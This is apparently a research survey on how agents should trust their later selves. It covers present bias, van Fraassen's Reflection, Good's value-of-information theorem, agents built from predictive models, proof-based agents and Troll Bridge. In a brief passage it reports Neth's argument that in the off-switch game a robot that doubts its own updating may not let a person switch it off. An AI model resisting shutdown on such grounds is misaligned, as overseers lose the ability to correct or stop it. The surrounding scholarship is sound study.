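Resoluteness gives the best outcome, or ties for it, in every row, but it is hard to achieve. In the coupon example, the resolute chooser must turn down a film worth 8 in week 3 for one that it then values at 6.5. An agent can resolve to do this and still fail, so it has to predict whether its resolution will hold. If it relies on a resolution that doesn't hold, it sees the third film, as the naive chooser does. A more reliable method is to remove the later choice. In week 1 the sophisticated chooser would exchange the coupon for one valid only in week 4, which it values at 6.5, compared with 3 for using the coupon now. O'Donoghue and Rabin take the demand for alcohol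 clinics and savings clubs as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated, since a naive person would see no need to restrict their own choices.

### Why a naive agent may never find out

The button agents never discover their false belief by waiting, but the naive chooser's prediction fails within a week, when it doesn't write the report in week 2 as it expected to. One would expect such an agent to learn from this.

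In Christensen and Murooka's model (*Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, 2019), an agent is unsure whether its later selves will be biased towards the present. It can find out for certain in any period, but doing so takes the whole period. It can't commit itself to any later act. An agent with consistent preferences always chooses to learn when learning is beneficial. An agent with the bias may put off learning, just as it puts off a task, because it overestimates how likely it is to learn and finish the task later.

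The agent may put off learning even when learning is free, because learning changes what the agent will do afterwards, and the new course of action may require effort that today's self would rather postpone. This happens only if the agent's preferences put its later selves in conflict with one another as well as with its present self. With the single weight β of the cinema example, the agent doesn't put off free learning.

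In one illustration, a person chooses between a university degree and an apprenticeship. If they knew about their bias, they would realize that they will never take on the initial effort of a degree, and they would start the apprenticeship now. But they think they are probably free of the bias, so they plan to go to university next year. They make the same plan every year and end up with neither.

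The model relies on the strong assumption that the agent draws no conclusion from its present impatience or past delays unless it spends a period thinking about them. An agent that updated its beliefs automatically would notice its record of delay. Christensen and Murooka therefore show that an agent can weigh advantages and disadvantages and still fail to learn, but they don't show how common this failure is.

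### Trusting tomorrow's probabilities

The naive chooser wrongly predicts what its later self will want. An agent can also be wrong about how good its later self's opinions will be. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this in 1984, which he called Reflection. Let P be today's credences, that is, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and let P′ be tomorrow's. For any statement H and any number r, the rule requires

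P(H | P′(H) = r) = r.

On the supposition that tomorrow's credence in H will be r, today's credence in H should be r as well. Averaging over the possible values of r gives a simpler consequence: today's credence should equal the credence one expects to have tomorrow. The careful calculator in the boxes problem meets this requirement. Tomorrow it will give box A either 0.95 or 0.05, and it thinks these equally likely. The average is 0.5, which is its credence today. (The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues is a different rule, about a system's beliefs concerning its present probabilities.)

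Van Fraassen's original argument was about betting. Suppose an agent thinks there is an even chance that its credence in H will be 0.5 tomorrow, but its credence in H today, conditional on that happening, is only 0.3. A bookmaker can then offer the agent three deals, each of which looks fair to it when offered.

- Today the agent sells, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if H is true. The sale is void if tomorrow's credence isn't 0.5.
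- Today the agent bets 10 cents at even odds that tomorrow's credence will be 0.5.
- Tomorrow, if its credence is 0.5, the agent buys the ticket back for 50 cents.

If tomorrow's credence is 0.5, the agent loses 20 cents on the ticket and wins 10 cents on the other bet. If it isn't, the agent loses the 10 cents. The agent is 10 cents worse off in both cases, whether or not H is true.

The rule nevertheless has absurd consequences in some cases. Suppose you know that a drug you will be given tonight will make you almost certain that you can fly. Reflection requires you to be almost certain of it now. Or suppose you had eggs for breakfast today, and you know that in a year you will have forgotten and will give this a credence of 0.1. Reflection requires you to doubt it today, even though you remember eating them. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives the more familiar case of a person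 who expects to drink this evening and then feel fit to drive. It seems right to discount that opinion in advance.

If these people are reasonable, the betting argument must be weaker than it looks. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), it depends on doubtful assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, a person can violate Reflection without facing a guaranteed loss, provided their credences obey the laws of probability and they update by conditionalization. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, a person who learns E sets their new credence in H to their old credence in H given E. A person who updates by any other rule remains exposed to a guaranteed loss without those assumptions.

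*Diachronic Dutch Books* describes R. A. Briggs's distinction between incoherence and self-doubt. Someone who believes a contradiction is incoherent, but someone who believes that they believe a contradiction may only be mistaken about themselves, and that belief could be true. Likewise, on this account, a person who fails to conditionalize is incoherent, while a person who violates Reflection may only suspect that they will fail to conditionalize.

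Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, therefore argues that an agent should obey Reflection only if it is certain that it will conditionalize on true evidence. Few agents can be certain of that, but Briggs shows from the laws of probability that an agent close to certain of it should come close to obeying Reflection. Trust in one's later opinions is then a matter of degree, like q in the boxes problem.

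Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats the later self as an advisor. If you defer to an advisor completely, you should believe what you expect they would believe if they also had your evidence. This rule handles the example of the eggs, because next year's self would agree with you if told what you remember now. The rule doesn't make the drugged self trustworthy, and an agent still has to decide whether a later self deserves such deference. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would drive him mad. He defended a more general version of his view without relying on the betting argument.

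### When free information is worth having

The case for waiting in the boxes problem rests on the idea that it is better to choose with more information. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof and finds that Frank Ramsey had a version in the 1920s.

Suppose an agent can choose now, or observe a result e at no cost and then choose. Let g(e, a) be the probability of the result e multiplied by the expected payoff of act a given e. Then

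- choosing now is worth the largest value, over all acts a, of Σₑ g(e, a);
- choosing later is worth Σₑ (the largest value, over all acts a, of g(e, a)).

An agent that waits for the result before choosing can take the best act for each possible result, while an agent that chooses now must take the same act whatever the result would have been. Waiting therefore can't do worse on average, and it does strictly better if no single act is best for every possible result.

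For the careful calculator, each result of the calculation has a probability of one half and makes one box worth $95 and the other $5. By these formulas, either box is therefore worth $47.50 + $2.50 = $50 tonight, and choosing tomorrow is worth $47.50 + $47.50 = $95.

The proof assumes, though its formulas don't show it, that today's agent is certain it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the act with the highest expected payoff. Skyrms gives two examples in which this assumption fails. In the first, a villain is about to put a worm into the agent's brain that will make it update as if the opposite of the observed result had occurred. In the second, a compulsive loser updates correctly and then picks the worst act available. In the boxes problem, either agent would open the box with the lower expected payoff and win $5 on average, so it would do better to guess tonight. If an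 agent assigns probability p to behaving like this tomorrow, waiting is worth 95 − 90p dollars, which exceeds the $50 from guessing tonight only if p is below one half.

Reflection can replace most of this premise. Let f(p) be the expected payoff of the best act when box A has probability p, which is the larger of 100p and 100(1 − p). An agent that obeys Reflection gives box A probability p today on the supposition that it will do so tomorrow, so on that supposition it values tomorrow's choice at f(p). Its probability today is also the expected value of its probability tomorrow. Because the graph of f is V-shaped, the expected value of f at tomorrow's probability is at least the value of f at today's. The agent therefore expects choosing tomorrow to be worth at least as much as choosing today. Skyrms's argument needs no further assumption about how the agent learns, but the agent must still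 expect to pick the best act according to its probability tomorrow.

Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, argues that a reasonable agent won't be certain that it will update well, and that such an agent can rationally refuse free information. Teachers refuse free information when they mark papers without looking at the names, since a teacher who knows that George got an A last time may overrate that grade as evidence about his new paper. Neth also argues that agents with such doubts sometimes make a series of choices that guarantees a loss, and that this doesn't necessarily make them irrational. He applies the point to the off-switch game, a model of whether a robot will let a person switch it off. The argument that the robot will allow this assumes that it is certain it will update well.

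An agent may not want its later self to make a choice, even if that later self will update perfectly. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a good predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. If the agent accepted a free look inside before choosing, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. But an agent that is going to take both boxes has probably found the opaque one empty, so it refuses to look. Good's theorem fails here because the agent now treats its later choice as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

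### Predicting a choice while making it

So far, the agents have treated their later choices as facts to predict. Some philosophers object to this. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* begins with a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only making a prediction. Something is wrong with this attitude, because he treats his own decision as if he were forecasting the weather.

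White's main example has the same structure as the boxes problem. It would be best to phone your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her. But phoning and then saying something cruel is worse than not phoning, and you know from past calls that you will probably be cruel if you phone. On a strict view, you should phone and be kind because you can, regardless of what you predict you will do. On the opposite view, you should weight each outcome by its probability. If a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −10 and no call 0, you should phone only if the chance that you will be kind is above one half.

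Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi gave a well-known argument for the strict view, holding that deliberation crowds out prediction. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up, and you judge that you will probably stay in bed. If you took this as a reason to get up, the more it persuaded you, the less likely you would be to stay in bed, and the weaker the reason would become. More generally, someone who regards a choice as open must also think they can overturn any prediction of it. White accepts this argument but points out, as Levi did, that it applies only to the choice you are making now. It doesn't rule out predicting what you will say once your mother has answered the phone.

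The same distinction applies to two of the formal agents. The program that took $5 instead of $10 went wrong by reasoning about its present choice, whereas the careless calculator that takes the $70 reasons about a later choice and would lose money on average if it refused to reason about it.

But White doesn't think expected value settles the matter. He argues for a constraint against opportunism, under which people may not use their own predicted wrongdoing to pursue interests they would have to set aside if they were better people. The prediction may therefore justify not phoning your mother if you want to spare her feelings, but it would be a poor excuse if you want the afternoon free to watch television. The constraint concerns responsibility for one's conduct, and people can still use self-prediction to cope with their own errors.

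### Agents built from predictive models

The same errors can arise in software, without present bias or the influence of a drug. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that learn to continue records of other agents' actions. One can turn such a program into an agent by telling it that the record ends in success and letting it take whatever action it predicts next. This method can fail even if the predictions are perfect.

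Their simplest example is a three-round game in which the player picks diamonds or hearts each round. Three diamonds win for certain. Any sequence that starts with hearts wins with probability one half, and all other sequences lose. The best plan is to play diamonds three times.

Suppose the records come from players who choose at random. One in eight of them plays three diamonds and wins. Half start with hearts, and half of those win, which is two in eight of all players. So two thirds of the winners started with hearts, and a model that predicts how winners play will start with hearts two times out of three. If it started with diamonds, it would play diamonds twice more, because every winner who started that way did. Starting with diamonds is therefore worth 1 to this model and only 1/4 to the players in its records, but the model chooses its first card as if a random player were going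 to choose the other two.

Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. It leads agents to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. Like the proof-based agents that quit a profitable game, these agents trust their later selves too little, but the cause is a wrong estimate, not Löb's theorem. More records of the same kind don't help, because the model already predicts those players correctly.

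The repair is to retrain the model on its own games. Each round replaces the model's policy with the way it plays in the games it wins. For the card game, this rule gives the following figures.

| Player | Chance of starting with diamonds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the records | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model told that it will win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
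| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The odds of diamonds double each time, because the model now finishes what it starts and has records of doing so. Douglas and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many rounds, situations and actions, the process converges on an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some chance in every situation. The condition is needed because a model that never began with diamonds would never collect evidence about how it would continue.

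They tested the idea on noughts and crosses with a model of 2.68 million parameters. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, told it to play as a winner, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games in which it moved first, and averaged the results over four repetitions. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. They also measured incoherence as the difference between the model's predictions with and without the information that it would win. An agent that already expected itself to play to win would show little difference.

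| Model told that it will win | Score moving first | Incoherence moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 4.48 | 0.615 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.823 | 4.05 | 0.678 | 5.20 |
| After two | 0.833 | 4.63 | 0.683 | 5.68 |

The scores rose, mostly in the first round. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and for the model moving first it ended higher than it began. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit, but it weakens the experiment as evidence that play improved because the model came to predict itself better.

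A second experiment produced an agent that trusted its own actions too much. A padlock has 15 switches. The first ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the last five vary. The experts in the records know the full code, so they are right whenever they flip one of the last five switches. A model trained on these records can only guess those five settings, but once it has flipped a switch, it treats its guess as an expert's move and predicts that the lock will open. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between its predictions of success and the true chances. Retraining the model on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, made its predictions account for how unreliable its guesses were and cut the gap from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still had no access to the code, so the rate at which it opened the lock hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

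Douglas and colleagues expect these errors to fade in language models that receive further training on their own outputs, but they didn't test any such models. They also suggest that developers might deliberately leave such errors in place to limit what a model can do.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Retraining corrects an agent's beliefs about itself between games, but an agent could also revise its beliefs about its own actions while it acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such agents, extending 2023 work by Catt and colleagues on a single agent that predicts itself. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent and how it learns, whereas in the usual theory the hypotheses are about the environment and the agent treats its own policy as separate. The agent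 predicts its own next action along with its next observation, and updates on both.

The agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on all of its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with reflective oracles, so their result describes an idealised agent that no ordinary program can implement exactly.

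These agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that predicts itself and its copy together expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. The same reasoning would lead an agent to press green twice in the two-button problem, provided it was confident that its two presses would match. However, Good's theorem fails for agents that reason this way, so they may refuse a free look into Newcomb's opaque box.

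Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agents don't take. An agent that expects to get the second step of a plan wrong may never take the first, and then it will never observe anything that corrects this expectation.

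## The requirement that self-trust be high and not wrong

The agents that quit a profitable game had too little trust in their later selves, while those that never pressed the button had too much. Self-trust therefore has to be high enough for the decision the agent faces, but no higher than the later self's actual behavior will justify.

### A lower limit and an upper limit

Let trust be the probability that the agent gives today to its later choices being good. The agent can properly rely on those choices when

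level the decision needs ≤ trust ≤ true chance that the later choices will be good.

In the boxes problem the decision needs a level of 0.7, because waiting beats taking $70 today only above that.

| Trust in tomorrow's choice | True chance | What the agent does | Average loss from a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.95 | Takes the $70 | $25 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Waits | None |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Waits | None |
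| 0.95 | 0.60 | Waits | $10 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Takes the $70 | None |

The agent in the last row is right to take the money. Its true chance is below 0.7, so no level of trust could satisfy both parts of the requirement. The requirement determines when an agent may rely on its later self, and a careless agent would not meet it by becoming more confident.

Trust of 0.8 is lower than the true chance in the second row, but it is high enough for this decision. If the offer today were $85 instead of $70, the same agent would take it and lose $10 on average. Too much trust is also harmless until a decision depends on a threshold between the true chance and the agent's trust. An agent with trust of 0.99 and a true chance of 0.95 rightly turns down $70, but it also turns down $97, which costs it $2 on average. An agent that can't foresee its future decisions should therefore keep its trust close to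 the true chance.

The "true chance" that the later self will choose well is the share of cases in which it would do so, out of all the cases that today's agent can't tell apart from the present one. The term needs a definition because a multiplication has only one right answer and the later self may be a program that always behaves the same way.

The two parts of the requirement come from different works. The forum post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* gives an informal version of the first part, that self-trust be high. It says that people seem to believe "things I believe are probably true", and that this is why they would not change themselves to stop acting on their beliefs. The post then describes a hypothetical agent that considers replacing its proof-finding machinery with a pseudo-random evaluator to save energy. If the agent had no confidence in its own deductions, it would see no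 loss in replacing the machinery.

Demski and colleagues raise the second part of the requirement, that self-trust not be wrong, when they criticize one of their own theorems. The theorem shows that a certain agent does not want to modify itself, but the proof simply assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good. An agent could believe this and still decide badly. They call the assumption bold and unjustifiable because nothing about how the agent decides supports it.

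### Certainty, proof and calibration

An agent rarely needs to be certain of its later choice to meet the requirement. In the boxes problem, it would need certainty before waiting only if it were offered the full $100 today, and then it would gain nothing by waiting. Certainty also exceeds the upper limit whenever the later self can make a mistake. The careful calculator opens the wrong box one time in twenty, so if it were certain of tomorrow's answer, it would turn down an offer of $99.

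Provable soundness is a separate requirement. An agent can have accurate trust of 0.95 without a proof that its later self's conclusions are true. It can also have such a proof and be wrong to rely on it, like the agents in Marcello's waterfall. Even a correct proof would show only that the later self's conclusions are true, and in the two-button problem true conclusions don't lead to the best choices.

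Calibration comes closer, since it compares probabilities with how often events happen. But an agent can be calibrated on average and wrong about the decision it faces. Suppose it gives its later choice a 0.95 probability of being right in each of 100 boxes problems. Ninety involve short numbers, and it gets all of those right. The other ten involve numbers too long for the hour, so it guesses and gets five right. It is right 95 times in 100, as it expected. But in each of the ten hard problems, the agent gives up $70 to wait, though waiting is worth only $50. The agent can see how long the numbers are before it decides, so its true chance of choosing correctly in a hard problem is 0.5, whatever the average over all 100.

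### A button that pays more each day

The level of self-trust that a decision needs can change from one day to the next. Suppose, in an example not taken from the literature, that pressing the button on day t is worth t/(t+1) and never pressing is worth 0. A press is then worth 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2 and 9/10 on day 9.

Let p be the agent's trust that tomorrow's self will press, and suppose the agent counts on nothing if tomorrow's self fails to. Waiting is then worth p × (t+1)/(t+2). This is more than t/(t+1) when

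p > t(t+2)/(t+1)² = 1 − 1/(t+1)².

The agent needs trust above 0.75 to wait on day 1, above 0.99 on day 9 and above 0.9999 on day 99. The following results are for four patterns of trust and assume that the agent presses when the two options are equal.

| Trust on day t | Day of the press | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Never | 0 |
| 1 − 1/(2(t+1)²) | Never | 0 |

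The fourth row shows that a designer can forbid certainty and still get an agent that always waits, though the first three rows might suggest otherwise. This agent's trust is 0.875 on day 1 and 0.995 on day 9, and it never reaches 1. The agent always waits because its trust is above the needed level every day. Each day it is at least 87.5% confident that tomorrow's self will press, and it is wrong every time.

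Trust of 0.99 is also inaccurate, at least as a belief that tomorrow's self will press. The agent holds that belief on day 1, but its later selves wait until day 9, so the belief is wrong for the first seven days, though the error happens to do no harm here.

The same number can be accurate if it describes a real risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance at each handover that the next agent never gets its turn and nobody presses. An agent that knows this should also press on day 9. The chance of reaching day 9 from day 1 is 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, so the plan is worth about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for pressing at once. Pressing on day 10 is worth the same, and no other plan is worth more.

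This is a numerical version of an argument about the procrastination paradox, from an online discussion of agents that usually, but not always, choose the better act. The argument was that such an agent's successor always has some chance of not pressing, so pressing now becomes worthwhile at some point, depending on how much the agent values a later press.

With these payoffs, the argument works only if a failure to press is final. Suppose instead that an agent that fails to press passes the button on, and that every later agent has at least a 1% chance of pressing. Then one of them will eventually press with probability 1, and a later press has a higher payoff. Waiting is therefore better every day, so the agents press only by accident.

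If the handovers never fail, no agent that always takes the better option can meet the requirement. On day t, if tomorrow's self will choose well, waiting is worth at least (t+1)/(t+2), which is more than the agent can get today, so it waits. The same is true every day, so the agent never presses, and waiting turns out to be worth nothing. No level of trust can fix this because the problem has no best day. The agent could still choose a day in advance, say day 99, and get 0.99. But it would have to trust its later self to press on that day, and be right, even though waiting until day 100 would then look slightly better.

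### A small risk at every handover

In the game with Quit, Continue and Explode, proof-based agents that ask about exploding first all quit, although none of them would ever explode. Replace their missing proofs with a probability. Suppose each successor explodes with a fixed chance q and otherwise continues. Continuing pays agent n the amount 2^(−n) and leads to one of these two outcomes, so its value Vₙ satisfies

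Vₙ = 2^(−n) − 10q + (1 − q)Vₙ₊₁.

For any q above 0, the solution is

Vₙ = 2^(1−n)/(1+q) − 10.

The first term is the expected sum of the payments before an explosion. The second is the full cost of exploding, because a fixed risk repeated forever is certain to end in an explosion. Agent 0 would get 2 if q were exactly zero. If q is one in a million, it expects to lose almost exactly 8. (This calculation, like the one for the button, is an illustration that doesn't come from the literature.)

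The total risk therefore matters more than the risk at each handover. If the total chance of a later explosion is Q, continuing is worth at most 2^(1−n) − 10Q to agent n. For this to be positive, Q has to be below 2^(1−n)/10.

| Agent | Most that continuing can earn | Total chance of explosion must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.625% |
| 10 | about 0.002 | about 0.02% |

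Later agents have less to gain but just as much to lose, so they need more trustworthy successors. An endless row of agents can meet the condition if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if agent 1 has a 1% chance of exploding and the risk halves with each later agent, the total risk that agent n faces never exceeds about a tenth of the limit.

A fixed risk is also less dangerous if later agents may quit. If q is 1%, the expected loss from each handover is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Agents 0 to 3 should continue because they would earn 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which are all more than 0.1. Agent 4 would earn only 0.0625, so it should quit. Working backwards from agent 4 gives agent 0 an expected total of about 1.47. To get this, agent 0 must accurately estimate both the 1% risk and its later selves' willingness to stop. If it wrongly expected them to go on forever, it would expect to lose about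 8 and would quit at once.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* raises the same concern about agents that sometimes act at random. Its agents base their decisions on a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them. Such an agent could take every act with some small probability to learn what each one leads to. According to the post, even a small chance of a bad act can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If the chance is one in a thousand at each decision, an agent that makes a thousand decisions has about a 63% chance of taking the bad act at least once.

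The post describes a second problem as more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it looks best or because the random rule calls for it, and the consequences may depend on which. Suppose another agent of similar ability tries to imitate it in a prisoner's dilemma, and can predict its deliberate choices but not its random ones. The other agent does not match the random betrayals, so they look profitable and the first agent learns to betray. But the other agent would predict and match a deliberate betrayal, so it would not bring the same profit.

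### Troll Bridge

In a decision problem called Troll Bridge, an agent wants to cross a river, and whether it crosses safely depends on its reason for crossing. An all-knowing troll lives under the bridge. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the troll as blowing up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as to experiment, without believing that crossing is worth doing.

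For an agent that acts on PA proofs, unsound reasoning can stand in for the dumb reason. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Staying pays 0, crossing safely pays 10 and crossing when the bridge blows up pays −10. The agent looks for a proof of each of the following sentences in turn and performs the act in the first one that PA proves:

- if I cross, I get 10;
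- if I stay, I get 10;
- if I cross, I get 0;
- if I stay, I get 0.

If PA proves none of them, the agent stays. Almost everyone who has considered the matter believes that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe, but the agent still does not cross. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves D, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
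3. Both of these conflict with D, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because a conditional with a false first part counts as true. This is the first sentence that the agent looks for, and finding a proof of it makes the agent cross.
5. PA can check all this, so it proves that the agent crosses. It has now proved a contradiction.
6. Since PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
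7. So if PA proves D, then D is true. Steps 1 to 6 use only the agent's program and the troll's rule, so PA can reproduce them, and PA ⊢ □D → D.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ D.

PA also proves that staying pays 0. If PA is sound, it proves nothing better about either act, and the agent stays.

A proof-based agent understandably doesn't cross, since it can't prove that PA is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. The proof of D is odd because it shows the agent that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when one would expect the agent to be unsure. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* asks how an agent could be justified in relying on a hypothetical that implies the agent's own reasoning is unsound.

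The agent makes the same decision when it uses probabilities, so a lack of probabilities doesn't explain the decision. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever its logic proves. It chooses the act with the higher expected payoff and doesn't cross if the payoffs are equal. The one exception is that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if this exception is the reason the agent crosses.

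1. Suppose the agent's logic proves D, and the agent crosses.
2. The expected payoff of crossing was then −10, which is less than 0, so the agent didn't cross because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the exception, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if D is provable, D is true. By Löb's theorem, D is provable.

If the agent were 99.99% confident that its logic was consistent and that it would cross only for a good reason, one would expect it to value crossing at 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 10 = 9.998, but it values crossing at −10. Changing the payoffs doesn't help, because the agent would still be certain of the explosion and would stay even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that the agent refuses to cross whatever its prior beliefs are. Even an agent that had crossed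 safely for years could come across the proof one day and never cross again.

### Trust on the supposition of each act

The agent at the bridge can satisfy the requirement as stated so far. Its confidence in its own logic can be 0.9999, which is high, and if the logic is consistent, this confidence isn't too high either. But it loses this confidence on the supposition that it crosses, and that is the probability it uses when it decides. The requirement therefore has to hold for each act the agent considers:

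level the decision needs ≤ trust, supposing I take act a ≤ true chance, if I take act a.

An agent's trust in its later reasoning may reasonably depend on which act it chooses. Suppose its records show that it usually sleeps badly before days on which it turns down sure money, and that it then makes mistakes in its sums. Its trust in tomorrow's calculation should be lower conditional on its turning down the $70. But suppose instead it reasons that only a reckless agent would turn down the money and that reckless agents calculate badly, so waiting is a bad idea. If its only reason for calling the choice reckless is the bad calculation it predicts, the argument is circular. An agent that accepts this argument takes the $70 and never finds out how well it would have calculated.

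Conditional trust is hardest to get right for acts that the agent is sure it won't take. *Embedded Agency* points out that the usual formula for conditional probability then gives 0/0. A rule that the agent must cross if it assigns crossing a probability of 0 is meant to prevent this, because a consistent agent that follows the rule can't be certain that it will stay. The rule also protects against the kind of proof that led the program in the five-and-ten problem to take $5. But in Troll Bridge, the troll punishes exactly the crossings that the rule produces, which leaves the agent open to a different bad proof.

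Random experiments don't solve the problem. If the agent occasionally crosses to see what happens, the troll blows up the bridge each time, because it counts an experiment as a dumb reason. The agent then collects accurate evidence about experimental crossings but none about deliberate ones.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* discusses a proposal to separate two kinds of "if". An observer who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge can rightly infer that the agent's logic has failed. The agent is asking what would happen if it crossed, and its answer can differ from the observer's. Crossing has no effect on whether PA is consistent, so the agent could still assign a probability of 0.9999 to PA's consistency when it imagines crossing. It would then value crossing at 9.998 and cross. It is difficult to say in general which beliefs an agent should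 keep when it imagines an act and which it should revise. For example, someone who imagines walking out in the rain should expect to get wet but shouldn't conclude that they must have gone mad.

One could also reject the problem as unfair. Demski and colleagues call a decision problem fair if success depends only on how rational the agent is, not on features such as its programming language. Under their definition, it can't depend on the details of how an agent thinks either. One of their formal conditions is that two policies with the same outward behaviour do equally well. Troll Bridge breaks this condition, because one agent can cross safely while another behaves the same way and loses the bridge. A theorem that assumes fairness therefore doesn't apply to Troll Bridge or to environments that punish whatever the agent is predicted to do.

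The problem's unfairness would excuse an agent that crossed and lost, but it doesn't explain why the agent is certain it would lose. If the agent's logic is consistent and it crosses because crossing looks better, the troll leaves it alone. The troll's threat is conditional, but the agent treats it as certain because of a proof about its own proofs. Even if a theory of self-trust leaves out hostile trolls because they are too rare to matter, it still needs to explain what went wrong in that reasoning.

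### Whether an agent can check its own accuracy

The requirement may seem impossible to follow, because an agent knows how much it trusts its later self but can't check whether that trust is correct without relying on its own reasoning. An agent that trusts itself too much feels just as justified as one that trusts itself the right amount. For some systems, this limit can be stated exactly. The system of Christiano and colleagues, for example, has to reject a true general statement about its own probabilities.

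One reply is that the agent's trust has to meet the requirement, but the agent doesn't have to certify that it does. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* defends a similar idea for decisions in general. Luminosity is the assumption that agents can always tell what they believe and what situation they are in. Without it, the paper recommends theories it calls "self-confident", on which agents should do what is best given their actual situation, even if they can't tell which situation that is. The paper concedes that such theories are sometimes hard to follow and can give strange advice, but argues that this is true of every decision theory without luminosity.

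This reply suits a designer who examines an agent from outside, as the designers of Payor's program do when they rely on the soundness of PA. It is less useful to an agent that has to decide what to do today, though that agent can still check some of its trust against its record. If it was 95% confident in each of 100 earlier calculations and got 80 right, it should lower its trust to about 0.8, which is still high enough to turn down the $70. If it got only 60 right, it should take the $70.

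Basing self-trust on a track record raises the problem of which cases to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident that the murderer is the third person in a line-up. The witness then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. Some doubt seems right, but it would be strange to discard direct evidence of a face because of a statistic about other people. According to the entry, there is no obvious general rule for settling such conflicts. A later self that has just spent an hour on a multiplication is in a similar position, since it has to weigh a particular result against a general record of mistakes.

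Some errors also leave no record, such as the waterfall agents' belief that somebody will press the button. So the objection is partly right. An agent can correct its self-trust for choices whose results it sees, but for a task with no deadline, it must rely on its design to get that trust right.

### Trust that makes itself true

A different objection is that the upper limit may not be fixed before the agent forms its trust. *On decision-prediction fixed points* describes a paradox of self-confidence. People who think they are competent believe they can improve, which encourages them to work at it and become more competent. People who think they are incompetent don't try, so they get worse. Each belief makes itself true, and each can seem rational to the person who holds it.

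Suppose we change the boxes problem so that the agent practises multiplication tonight only if it plans to come back tomorrow, and it comes back only if its trust is above 0.7. Its true chance of being right is 0.95 with practice and 0.6 without. An agent with trust of 0.95 practises, while an agent with trust of 0.6 takes the $70 and doesn't practise. Both are right about themselves, so the truth alone doesn't settle which trust the agent should have.

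The requirement that trust be high does favour one of them, because only trust of 0.95 is high enough for the agent to wait, and waiting is then worth $95. Self-fulfilling trust allows more beliefs to be accurate, but not every hopeful one. Trust of 0.99 would also lead the agent to practise, but its true chance would still be 0.95, so that trust would be too high. If the agent can foresee how practice will affect it, it can compare the two outcomes and choose to practise, so it has a reason for its confidence.

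Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz proves, from two assumptions he considers fairly uncontroversial, that if a plan is best by this standard on the supposition that the agent will follow it, the rest of the plan stays best on that supposition as the agent carries it out. An agent that trusts itself to follow such a plan therefore has no reason to abandon it partway through.

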